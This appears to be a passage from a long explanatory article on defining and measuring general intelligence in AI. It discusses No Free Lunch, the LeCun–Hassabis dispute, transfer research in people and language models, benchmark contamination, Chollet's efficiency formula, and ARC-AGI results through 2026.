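| Are they edible? | Guess "yes, yes" | Guess "yes, no" |
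|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 2 | 1 |
| yes, no | 1 | 2 |
| no, yes | 1 | 0 |
| no, no | 0 | 1 |
| Total out of 8 | 4 | 4 |

The other two guesses also total 4, so any guess is right half the time on average. The thousand mushrooms don't help, because all four possibilities are equally consistent with them.

The result depends on treating all four possibilities as equally likely. Suppose instead that the two mushrooms tend to be alike, with a 40% chance that both are edible, a 40% chance that both are inedible, and a 10% chance of each mixed case. Someone who learns the truth about the first mushroom and guesses the same for the second will be right 80% of the time, while someone who guesses the opposite will be right 20% of the time. Here, learning about one mushroom helps predict the other, and some learners do much better than others.

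Real datasets seem to share structure that a learner can use. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, point out that if all datasets were equally likely, nearly all of them would be noise. At most about one in half a million random strings of bits can be shortened by even 20 bits, whereas real datasets usually compress a great deal. In one experiment, they rearranged tables on subjects such as airline delays into images and fed them to networks designed for computer vision. The networks learned to predict the labels, although the tables had none of the spatial structure of a picture. Goldblum and colleagues argue that real problems and neural networks share a tendency towards simplicity, so a single learner can handle many of these problems.

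Wolpert warns that showing that real problems are unevenly distributed is not enough to choose an algorithm. The algorithm must also suit that distribution, and one that predicted the opposite of every pattern would do terribly in an orderly world. The experiments give some reason to think that neural networks do suit the distribution of real problems, although the experiments cover only a small sample of what people might want to learn.

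No Free Lunch therefore means that no agent can outperform all others on average when all conceivable problems count equally, but an agent could still be good at nearly every problem anyone will ever meet. As Legg and Hutter noted, the theorem doesn't apply to universal intelligence, because they don't weight environments equally.

### Are people general?

Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued publicly about this question in December 2025. LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, held that human intelligence is specialised. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

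LeCun and three co-authors then set out the case at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that human intelligence "is not general in any meaningful way", that an AI doesn't need generality to be extremely useful, and that nobody agrees on what AGI means. They also argue that the existing definitions all fail, and that the field should aim for fast adaptation instead. The points about usefulness and disagreement are easy to accept. The claim about human intelligence matters most, because they use it to reject every definition that treats human abilities as the model of generality.

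Goldfeder and colleagues use Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, as their main example. Computers beat him easily, and it isn't very hard to write a program that does. The researchers infer that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, that people in general are bad at it, and that we think ourselves general because we can't see our own blind spots.

People may be bad at chess, but it doesn't follow that they are not general. Losing to a chess engine shows only that a person is less capable at chess, and the engine that beats Carlsen can't do anything else. Legg and Hutter's measure, which Goldfeder and colleagues cite, ranks Deep Blue below a very simple learner because Deep Blue is so narrow. The chess example even counts slightly against Goldfeder and colleagues' claim that people adapt well only to the kinds of task they evolved for, since nobody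 evolved to play chess and millions of people have learned to play it tolerably.

To show a lack of generality, they would need tasks that people can't learn to do at all, or can do only very badly. They mention echolocation, which many animals manage better than we do, though partly because they have the right ears. Their more general argument is that we can represent only a minute fraction of the vast space of possible functions. This is true. A rule that gives a yes or no answer for every combination of 300 yes/no inputs has $2^{300}$ answers to specify, about $10^{90}$, and most such rules have no shorter description. The observable universe has only about $10^{80}$ atoms, so no computer could store such a rule either. If this makes people specialised, every possible machine is specialised too, and we learn nothing about people by calling them specialised.

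According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Hassabis holds that a brain is general in the way a Turing machine is, so it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. The physicist David Deutsch holds that this kind of universality is all or nothing. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that brains are even approximately Turing-complete, and add that real people have finite memory, time and attention, so we can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems".

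Much of this dispute is about resources. Hassabis is talking about what a brain could do with unlimited resources, and LeCun about what it can do with the resources it has. Both could be right, but unlimited resources make generality too easy to attain. A clerk with enough paper and time, or a cheap laptop with enough memory, could carry out any program without learning anything. Being able to run every program is very different from being able to find the right one, and we want to know how well a mind can find it.

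Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that no system could be truly general. They cite the No Free Lunch theorem against any definition that covers everything computable, and call Legg and Hutter's definition, among others, infeasible. As we have seen, the theorem doesn't apply to a weighted measure. They then restate the point in terms of energy, arguing that a system that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. This would be a serious problem for a system that had to prepare for every task separately and in advance, but much less of one for a system that uses the same skills for many tasks, or that waits to see which tasks come up and learns those.

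Goldfeder and colleagues argue more convincingly that specialists tend to outperform generalists at their own specialities. Biologists find that an organism suited to many environments rarely has the ideal traits for any one of them. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, succeeded by concentrating on a single problem, and Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that a system that also folded laundry would match it. They make an exception for systems that develop specialised parts internally, which makes the claim hard to test, because one could say that almost any successful generalist has such parts. Even if generality does reduce peak performance, that is a reason not to want it, and it presupposes that some systems are more general than others.

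Their remaining objection is to the word "general". Chollet wrote that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense, and they call this a contradiction in terms. But in ordinary usage, something can be general and still have limits. A general hospital, for example, treats most illnesses but sends some patients elsewhere.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. It doesn't need to have all the skills at once, so their proposal avoids the objection about spreading resources too thinly.

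Goldfeder and colleagues propose giving up on generality, but SAI, their alternative, is still very general. Hassabis's definition of AGI, which they reject, requires a system to do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do. SAI also covers physical tasks, requires better-than-human results, and extends to tasks beyond human reach. The main change is that SAI judges a system by what it can learn to do rather than what it can already do, and Legg and Hutter had gone some way in that direction. Goldfeder and colleagues say that Legg and Hutter emphasise ability over adaptability, but an agent that didn't adapt would do badly on Legg and Hutter's measure, which tests it in unknown environments.

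The definition of SAI also leaves its scope open. Goldfeder and colleagues include tasks beyond human reach only if they have "utility", to exclude infinitely many pointless ones, but they leave others to define utility. Measuring the speed of learning also requires a choice of tasks. If one system learns new games in minutes and new crafts in months, and another does the reverse, we can't say which adapts faster until we decide how much games and crafts should count.

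## Transfer to domains nobody prepared the system for

A system may do a thousand tasks well because its developers trained it on each one, and then fail at the next. Such a system has breadth but little transfer, because what it learned helps little with new tasks. A list of scores is enough to show breadth, but testing for transfer requires a comparison. For example, we could train one of two copies of a program in chess, then give both the same lessons in Go and see which does better. If the copy trained in chess does worse, perhaps because its chess habits interfere with learning Go, the transfer is negative.

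### Transfer in people

Psychologists have made this kind of comparison with people for more than a century, mostly with disappointing results. They distinguish near transfer, between closely related domains, from far transfer, between loosely related ones. In *Cognitive Training*, Gobet and Sala (2022) give the example of studying algebra to get better at geometry (near transfer) or Chinese (far transfer).

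In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth found that skills transfer poorly even between tasks that look almost the same. They had people guess the areas of rectangles and told them the true area after each guess. After a thousand or more guesses, people were much better at judging rectangles, but they had usually improved less at judging other shapes of similar size. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task probably helps with another only where the two share "identical elements". For example, someone who has learned what a rectangle of 49 square centimetres looks like can judge a triangle by comparing it with that rectangle, so the remembered rectangle is the element the two tasks share.

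Gobet and Sala pooled 14 meta-analyses, covering 21,968 people who had practised memory exercises, video games, music or chess. Practice improved performance on similar tasks (near transfer), but the average gain on dissimilar tasks (far transfer) was 0.12 standard deviations, or just under 2 points on an IQ test. That average fell to zero when they corrected for the tendency to publish positive results and counted only studies in which the control group also did some activity. (People who do nothing don't expect to improve, and expectations can affect scores.) Gobet and Sala conclude that far transfer does not exist.

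That seems too strong. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, had argued that no single figure can describe far transfer, because two tasks can be far apart in nine ways. Three concern what someone transfers: the kind of skill, the change in performance, and the demands on memory. The other six concern the context: the field of knowledge, the place, the time that has passed, the purpose, the social setting, and the medium, such as speech or writing. They found substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions and no tests under many others. Gobet and Sala reply that they looked for real differences between types of training and found none, but their reply covers only the fairly short programmes they pooled.

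Schooling lasts for years and may do more. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined data on more than 600,000 people and found that an extra year of education raised IQ by about 1 to 5 points, as *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer’s disease* reports. The gain was 5.2 points for starting school a year earlier but only 1.2 for a year of higher education, and *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* questions whether the smaller gain is real. Even the larger gain may not be far transfer, because *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability, or in Specific Skills?* (Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015) found that education improved specific skills rather than general ability.

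A change of place and purpose can be enough to stop a skill from transferring, even when the task is much the same. *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics* (Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) reports on tests of children in India, including 1,436 who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi. Nearly all the working children handled complex sums at work. Schoolchildren were more accurate than the working children on simple abstract problems, but only 1% could solve a market problem that more than a third of the working children got right. Children who both worked and went to school did badly in class "despite being extraordinarily good at mental math", as Banerjee told MIT News.

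If general intelligence required far transfer in the psychologists' sense, most people would seem to lack it. But Thorndike and Woodworth pointed out that they had tested only how well people did at the second task, not how fast they would then improve at it. A chess player may do no better than anyone else in the first Chinese lesson and still learn Chinese. When we call people generally intelligent, we usually mean that they can use what they already know to take on something new, not that practising one thing makes them better at everything else.

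### Chollet's ladder

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines generalization roughly as the ability to handle situations or tasks that differ from earlier ones, and distinguishes several degrees of it.

| Degree | What is new | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | a noughts-and-crosses program that has worked through every possible game |
| Local | further cases of a known task | a program that sorts new photographs of cats and dogs |
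| Broad | unforeseen situations within one domain | a robot that can make coffee in a kitchen it has never entered |
| Extreme | whole tasks and domains that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones | people |

Chollet reserves the word "generality" for extreme generalization over the tasks and domains of human experience. In 2019 he doubted that even the most advanced AI systems had reached the lower level of broad generalization. Breadth alone doesn't raise a system's level, because a system that can handle new cases of a thousand known tasks still generalizes only locally.

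It also matters to whom a situation is new. System-centric generalization is the ability to handle situations that are new to the system, while developer-aware generalization requires that they also be new to its developers. For example, in the 1960s Thomas Evans wrote a program called ANALOGY that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. A particular puzzle could be new to the program, but Evans knew that type of puzzle and had coded a method for solving it, so the program showed only system-centric generalization.

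A person who plays chess well must have learned it, but a program's developers may have supplied the skill. Only developer-aware generalization, the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have encountered, therefore tests generality. Chollet argues that adding tasks to a benchmark does not solve the problem if developers know the tasks in advance, since they can prepare the system for each one. New levels of a familiar video game don't solve it either, because the task is still one the developers know.

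A language model may have been trained on text about subjects its developers know nothing about. A developer who knows no Georgian might be surprised when a model drafts a lease in Georgian, but the training data could include many Georgian leases. A fair test needs a task that is new both to the developers and to everyone whose writing is in the training data.

### How neural networks transfer

A neural network computes its output in layers. The earlier layers turn the input into intermediate quantities called features, which can represent whether a sentence is a question or which word a pronoun refers to, and the later layers combine them. If two tasks depend on the same features, training on one can improve performance on the other. Shared features play much the same role as Thorndike and Woodworth's identical elements.

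Pretraining is the long first stage of training, which uses large amounts of varied text. The same weights have to help predict recipes, court judgments and computer code, so the network tends to develop features that are useful for many subjects. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. It can be short because most of the necessary features already exist. But it also changes weights that other tasks rely on, so a model can lose old skills while it gains new ones. Researchers call severe losses of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

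### Does training in mathematics help with anything else?

In several recent experiments, researchers took a pretrained model, trained it further on mathematics alone, and tested it on other subjects. Two methods of further training are common. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked solutions, often written by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes several attempts at each problem, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely.

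In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's open model Qwen3-14B on the same mathematics problems using either imitation or reinforcement learning (RL). Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 13% to 52% with imitation and to 56% with RL. On a test of following instructions, its score fell from 69% to 42% with imitation but was almost unchanged, at 70%, with RL. Huan and colleagues also examined more than 20 published models and found that those trained with RL kept or improved their other skills more consistently.

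In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) then ran RL on the same Qwen model and on Google's Gemma 3, using mathematics problems from Huan and colleagues' project. The table gives percentage scores before and after RL on mathematics alone.

| Test | Qwen (Huan and colleagues) | Qwen (Cheng and colleagues) | Gemma (Cheng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 13.0 → 55.7 | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
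| Programming | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| Planning | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| Spotting made-up statements | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |
| Using software tools | not tested | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |

Transfer looks much less consistent in the newer results. Training on the same mathematics problems made Qwen better at planning and worse at using tools, but had the opposite effect on Gemma. So we can't use a model's gains in mathematics to predict how its other skills will change.

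Some of the apparent transfer may also come from how the tests are scored. Both teams began with the same Qwen model, but it scored 10.7% on the planning test in one study and 54.3% in the other. That difference must come from the testing conditions, such as the wording of the questions or which answers the marking software could read. Part of what Qwen learned may have been how to format its answers so the software could read them.

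This affects Huan and colleagues' main statistic, the transferability index, which divides the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics and multiplies the result by 100. The RL model's index for other reasoning tests was 79.6. Without the planning test, where a very low starting score made the relative gain enormous, the index would be only about 15, which is still positive transfer but much weaker.

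The harm from imitation may be exaggerated for the same reason. Both models that Cheng and colleagues trained by imitation scored 0% at spotting made-up statements. Random yes-or-no answers should get about half right, so the models probably failed to answer in the required form.

Huan and colleagues think RL does less harm than imitation because it disturbs the model's features less. By their measure, RL shifted the features by 8.5 on mathematics, and imitation shifted them by 19.2. But on the tests that need little reasoning, where the imitation-trained model lost most, the shifts were almost equal, at 36.9 and 38.2, so disturbance can't be the whole explanation.

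Cheng and colleagues offer a different one. In their simplified mathematical model, answering a problem has two steps, choosing a strategy and carrying it out. Training on mathematics makes some strategies more likely, and this preference spreads to other problems with similar features. For a single training problem $x$ and a new problem $x'$, the probability of choosing strategy $z$ after training is

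$$\pi_{\text{after}}(z\mid x')\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{before}}(z\mid x')\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(z\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(z\mid x)}\right]^{c},$$

where $c$ measures how much the features of the two problems overlap, and $\propto$ means that we rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the model starts out equally likely to work backwards or check every case on both problems. Training then makes it work backwards 80% of the time on the first problem, which is odds of 4 to 1. If $c=0$, nothing changes on the new problem. If $c=0.5$, the odds of working backwards on the new problem become $\sqrt{4}=2$ to 1, or 67% of the time. This change helps if working backwards solves the new problem, but hurts if only checking every case does.

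This fits the mixed results quite well. It also means a model could improve in a new domain just by choosing better among methods it already had, without learning anything new about the domain. Cheng and colleagues compared Qwen's answers to 240 questions before and after RL, with 16 attempts at each question. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About one in eight answers after RL used a method that had not appeared in the attempts at that question before RL, though the model may already have used such methods on rare occasions.

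Transfer can also work better in one direction than the other. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) reports that training a model to pick the best of several mathematical solutions also made it better at picking the best computer program. Training on programs helped only a little with mathematics. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares subjects with checkable answers to open-ended conversation. RL on conversation, with a second model scoring the answers, improved mathematics and programming nearly as much as RL on mathematics, but rewarding only verifiably correct answers brought limited gains in conversation.

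All these experiments used fairly small models, so the largest models may behave differently. A more basic limitation is that only the last stage of training left out other subjects. Pretraining had already exposed Qwen and Gemma to a great deal of text about programming, planning and most other subjects in the tests. The experiments therefore show that training on one subject can change how well a model uses its existing knowledge of another. They don't show that a model can handle a domain that was absent from its training.

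### Contamination

A test can't show that a model can handle new tasks if the model was trained on the test questions. The presence of test material in training data, called contamination, is hard to avoid when developers train on much of the public internet, because people post test questions and discuss the answers there.

Developers can search the training data for long runs of words from the test, but this misses paraphrases and translations, and outsiders seldom have access to the data. An outsider can give the model the first half of a question and see whether it completes the rest word for word, or change the names and numbers in the questions and see whether the score drops. Another method is to compare scores on questions published before and after the developers collected their data. LiveCodeBench, the programming test in the table above, records the dates of its questions for this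 purpose. A sudden drop on questions published after the data was collected suggests that the model had memorised older answers, unless the newer questions are harder.

Keeping the questions secret is safer still, but it doesn't prevent what Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, call knowledge overfitting. A model may do well on secret questions because it has trained on many public ones of the same type. The earlier ARC puzzles, for instance, consist of grids of coloured squares, which testers give to language models as grids of numbers. Chollet and colleagues did not mention ARC or colours in their instructions to Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, but in its reasoning the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the correct ARC colours. It could hardly have got this from the numbers alone, so its training data almost certainly included a good deal of ARC material.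 Chollet and colleagues could not determine whether this was deliberate or how much it had raised the score.

The usual checks aren't designed to catch this, because they look for copies of particular questions. On the ladder, the secret puzzles had become more cases of a known task. An open mathematical problem is less vulnerable to ordinary contamination, since nobody has written down the answer, but mathematics is still a domain the model has been trained on extensively.

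### Is covering the world as good as transfer?

A model trained on most of what people have written will encounter few domains that its training has not prepared it for at all, so one could conclude that it hardly needs transfer. A system that already knows how to treat every known disease, for example, does not need to work out the treatment for one from what it knows about another.

Kriuk describes the result of scaling up models as "broader narrow intelligence". This is fair if generality means adaptation, but it leaves out what such a system would be unable to do. Chollet and colleagues were more specific in January 2026, when they wrote that AI could reliably automate a task if its training data covered the domain and its answers could be checked, and that human reasoning does not depend on knowledge in the same way. The contrast with people seems exaggerated, given how badly Indian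 schoolchildren did with market arithmetic. Astra's high scores on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 later that year also suggest that AI reasoning now depends less on familiar material.

A better argument against relying on coverage is that the world changes. In January 2020, doctors had to treat patients with a disease that no textbook described. They drew on what they knew about other viral infections, and some of it turned out not to apply. A model whose training data ended in 2019 would have had to do the same, however broad that data was.

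Most changes are less dramatic. A new tax law usually resembles the old one, so a model that can read the new law in its context window may need only near transfer to apply it. Developers can also retrain a model to cover the changes, but this takes time. Fraud is harder because criminals look for schemes the system has not seen, and they have more reason to invent new ones as it gets better at recognising those it knows.

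## How quickly a system learns a new skill

A bank facing a new kind of fraud would rather have a system that learns to recognise it from three cases than one that needs three thousand, even if both end up equally good at it. Chollet defines intelligence as this kind of efficiency, the rate at which a system turns priors and experience into new skill across some range of tasks. Priors are what the system knows about a task before it starts, and experience is the relevant information it receives while practising.

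Chollet doesn't measure skill alone because developers can "buy" it, either by building in the knowledge or by supplying unlimited practice.

### Chollet's formula

For a single task, the formula in its simple form is

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{skill}\times\text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}.$$

The full version averages this over all tasks in the scope and gives more weight to tasks we value more. It also averages over the courses of practice a learner might get, so a learner that reaches the required skill only half the time earns about half the credit.

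Chollet measures every quantity in the denominator by program length, the measure Legg and Hutter used. Suppose the shortest program that plays a certain card game well is 1,000 bits long, and call that program the solution.

- Skill is the average score the system reaches at the task after practice.
- Priors are the share of the solution that the system already contains. If someone with access to the system could write the solution by adding only 600 bits, the priors are 0.4.
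- Experience is the relevant information that practice offers, as a share of the solution. At each step it includes only what is still new to the learner, so repeats cost a fast learner nothing, but a slow learner that needs them pays for them.
- Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that someone would still have to add, given both the starting system and the simplest program that gets every practice case right. It is low when practice closely resembles the test.

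Chollet illustrates generalization difficulty with points on a line. A program learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule that fits both is that positive numbers are true, but this fails if the next point, −0.1, is also true. A program that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would label it correctly, though it is longer. Generalization difficulty is higher when the simplest rule needs more changes to fit the new points.

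Suppose two learners take up the card game, both starting with 400 of the 1,000 bits. A set of lessons contains the other 600. The fast learner absorbs all 600 at once, so its experience is 0.6. The slow learner absorbs only 200 bits at a time, so it needs the same lessons three times. The lessons contain 600 bits that are new to it the first time, 400 the second and 200 the third, so its experience is 1.2. Both reach a skill of 1, and the generalization difficulty is 0.4 for both because they started with the same knowledge and had the same lessons.

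$$\text{fast: }\frac{1\times 0.4}{0.4+0.6}=0.40\qquad\qquad\text{slow: }\frac{1\times 0.4}{0.4+1.2}=0.25$$

A third learner, whose developers built in 900 of the 1,000 bits, would need less practice than either of the others. But it has only a tenth of the solution left to learn, so its generalization difficulty is at most 0.1 and its score is at most 0.1/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.1. Block's table of ready-made replies scores zero because it has nothing left to learn.

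As with universal intelligence, nobody can calculate these scores exactly for a real system. Chollet also says that quantifying all of a system's prior knowledge would generally be impractical. He recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, on the same tasks and to the same standard of skill. He would then count the system that reaches that standard with less experience as more intelligent.

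### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, to allow such comparisons. It controls experience by giving about three examples per puzzle, and priors by assuming only what psychologists call core knowledge, which people have from birth or acquire very early. This knowledge covers the persistence of objects, the pursuit of goals, small numbers and basic geometry. The puzzles contain no words or familiar symbols.

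Each example shows a coloured grid before and after some change. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every square right. In one puzzle, the rule is to complete a symmetrical pattern, and in another, a line grows until it hits an obstacle and rebounds. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but often requires several rules in sequence. People take about 30 seconds on an average ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and 300 seconds on an average ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). (Chollet founded ARC Prize with Mike Knoop to run these tests.)

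Larger training runs alone raised language models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 only slightly. Scores rose sharply with models that reason at length before answering. In December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported 75.7% for OpenAI's o3. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* calculates from the published human results that the average person who took ARC-AGI-2 probably scored 53% or lower.

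It is hard to say how much of this is fast learning, since models seem to have trained on a good deal of ARC material. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could even have a model invent millions of new puzzles, solve them and train on the reasoning. That model would have learned from far more than three examples, but readers couldn't tell this from its score.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

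ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. In the game cd82, for example, the player has to discover that one key turns a container, that another dips it in paint, and that the aim is to reproduce a pattern shown in the corner. In later levels, the player has to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

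The designers tried to limit the effects of luck and familiarity. They rejected a level if random play won it more than once in 10,000 attempts. They also treated two games as too similar if one program could play both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. Only 25 of the games are public. The other 110 are harder and have largely different rules, so practising on the public ones should be of limited help.

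An AI's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the AI completes it in $a$, the level score is

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

up to a cap of 115%. An AI that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 25%. Later levels count for more, and an AI that misses any level can't get full marks for the game. Thinking is free, because only moves in the game count as actions.

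Accounts of the human baseline differ because ARC Prize changed it. At launch, the baseline was the number of actions the second-best tester took. In April, ARC Prize announced in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* that it would use the median instead, partly because one lucky early choice could let a single tester set an almost unbeatable standard. ARC Prize calculates the median separately for each level, counting only the people who completed that level. If their number is even, it uses the slower of the middle two, according to *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*.

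The average person scores below 100% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize often says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two testers finished each one. Its figures for the public games add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI estimated in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average tester would score 48%.

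momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, complains that the metric guarantees high human scores and punishes any AI below human level. The first half of this complaint is fair. The second half can't explain how badly the models did at first, though. ARC Prize stops an AI after five times the baseline number of actions, and $(1/5)^2$ is 4%, so a model that finished every level as slowly as the rules allow would still have scored 4%. The models of spring 2026 scored less than 1%, so they must have failed nearly every level.

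### From under 1% to 100%

The table shows selected scores on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. ARC Prize now reports scores from a second harness, the Provider Adapter (explained below), alongside those from its standard one. The standard-harness scores for October and November come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
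|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 recordings and found that the models usually noticed what a key did but couldn't use such observations to work out how the game worked. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had seen the container turn by its fourth step and the paint work by its sixth, but it never combined the two observations. GPT-5.5 mistook another game for the old bat-and-ball game Breakout. Opus also won the first level of a game in 37 actions with a wrong idea of what clicking did, then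 kept that idea on the second level and got no further.

Astra usually got the rules right. ARC Prize found that Astra invented a compact notation for each game, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", to track objects and plan moves. In the Provider Adapter, at its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a model understood a game, it generally played about as efficiently as people do, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games.

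Some models still lag, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5, which in October scored 61.3% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.82% on ARC-AGI-3. Being good at inferring rules from examples is therefore not enough for finding them by experiment.

### What the harness gap shows

ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter lets a model use the memory features its developer built. With the adapter, Astra keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and software condenses a long history instead of cutting it off.

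OpenAI had pushed for this in July. It found that the official harness of the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model repeatedly had to work out the game again. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize defended its harness, arguing that a standard setup without provider-specific settings makes comparisons fair. ARC Prize has reported scores from both kinds of setup since September.

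Human testers had no notepad but kept their memory between moves, so the Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people. The standard harness is fairer for comparing models under identical conditions, although it also tests how well a model takes notes. Extra thinking seems to make up for some of the forgetting. Astra's standard scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the reasoning setting, whereas its Provider Adapter scores were all between 96.7% and 99.9%.

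Most of the progress from July to September came from the model, although the harness accounts for much of the gap between Astra's two scores. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games with the same two memory features that Astra had when it scored 99.9% on harder games. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* therefore overstates the harness's role in its title.

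A harness that contains a strategy for the games is a different case. One built at Duke University, with knowledge of a few public games, raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. Engineers had evidently supplied part of the skill. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* describes a harness called Schema that is harder to classify. It makes a model write the rules of the game as a program, check the program against the game so far, and plan with it. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, it scored 99% on the public games. Schema doesn't contain any particular game's rules, but it supplies a method for finding them, and working out how to find them is a good part of what ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to test.

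Neither of ARC Prize's harnesses changes a model's weights, so whatever Astra learned about a game was in its context. Learning a game this way does not show that Astra could still play it a week later.

### Is efficiency the right criterion?

Judging a system by how it learns avoids the problem of incomplete task lists, but it requires knowing how much the system knew beforehand.

Hardly anyone can find out how much relevant knowledge and practice a pretrained model already has. Having read much of the internet doesn't in itself count against the model, because Chollet's priors include only what is relevant to the task, and few web pages help with the video game cd82. But descriptions of thousands of other video games may help, and so may practice on similar games during training. Knowledge of other games can also do harm, as it did with GPT-5.5's Breakout theory. The adults who set the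 human baseline also had more than core knowledge, since many of them must have played video games for years.

This uncertainty can change which system rates higher. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small model from scratch on only about a thousand ARC puzzles, and it scored 44%. GPT-6.2 scored 98.5% on the same kind of puzzle, a little over twice as high. If GPT-6.2 needed more than about twice as much relevant information to reach its score, Chollet's formula would rate Vakde's model as more intelligent, other things being equal. GPT-6.2 very probably did need that much, but few people would call Vakde's model more general, since it can only do ARC puzzles. The formula avoids this result only if the scope includes many other tasks.

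Researchers must also choose which resource a system should use efficiently. *ARC-AGI-3* lists data, time, computation and risk, and makes what it calls an "opinionated decision" to represent them all by the number of actions. This makes sense where each action is costly or dangerous, as when a chemist chooses which experiment to run next. It is less suitable where mistakes do no harm but choosing each action takes a lot of computation.

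These measures can give very different results for the same system. Astra needed about half as many actions per level as the median person, but its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. It also estimates that the energy a brain uses in one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent if bought as electricity. This last comparison somewhat overstates Astra's disadvantage, because OpenAI's prices have to cover much more than electricity. Even so, Astra doesn't fit Chollet's 2019 suggestion that efficiency with information is often a good guide to efficiency with energy.

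### Why a perfect score isn't AGI

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. Astra has now matched human learning efficiency on ARC Prize's own test. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it said when it launched the test that saturating it would not be proof of AGI.

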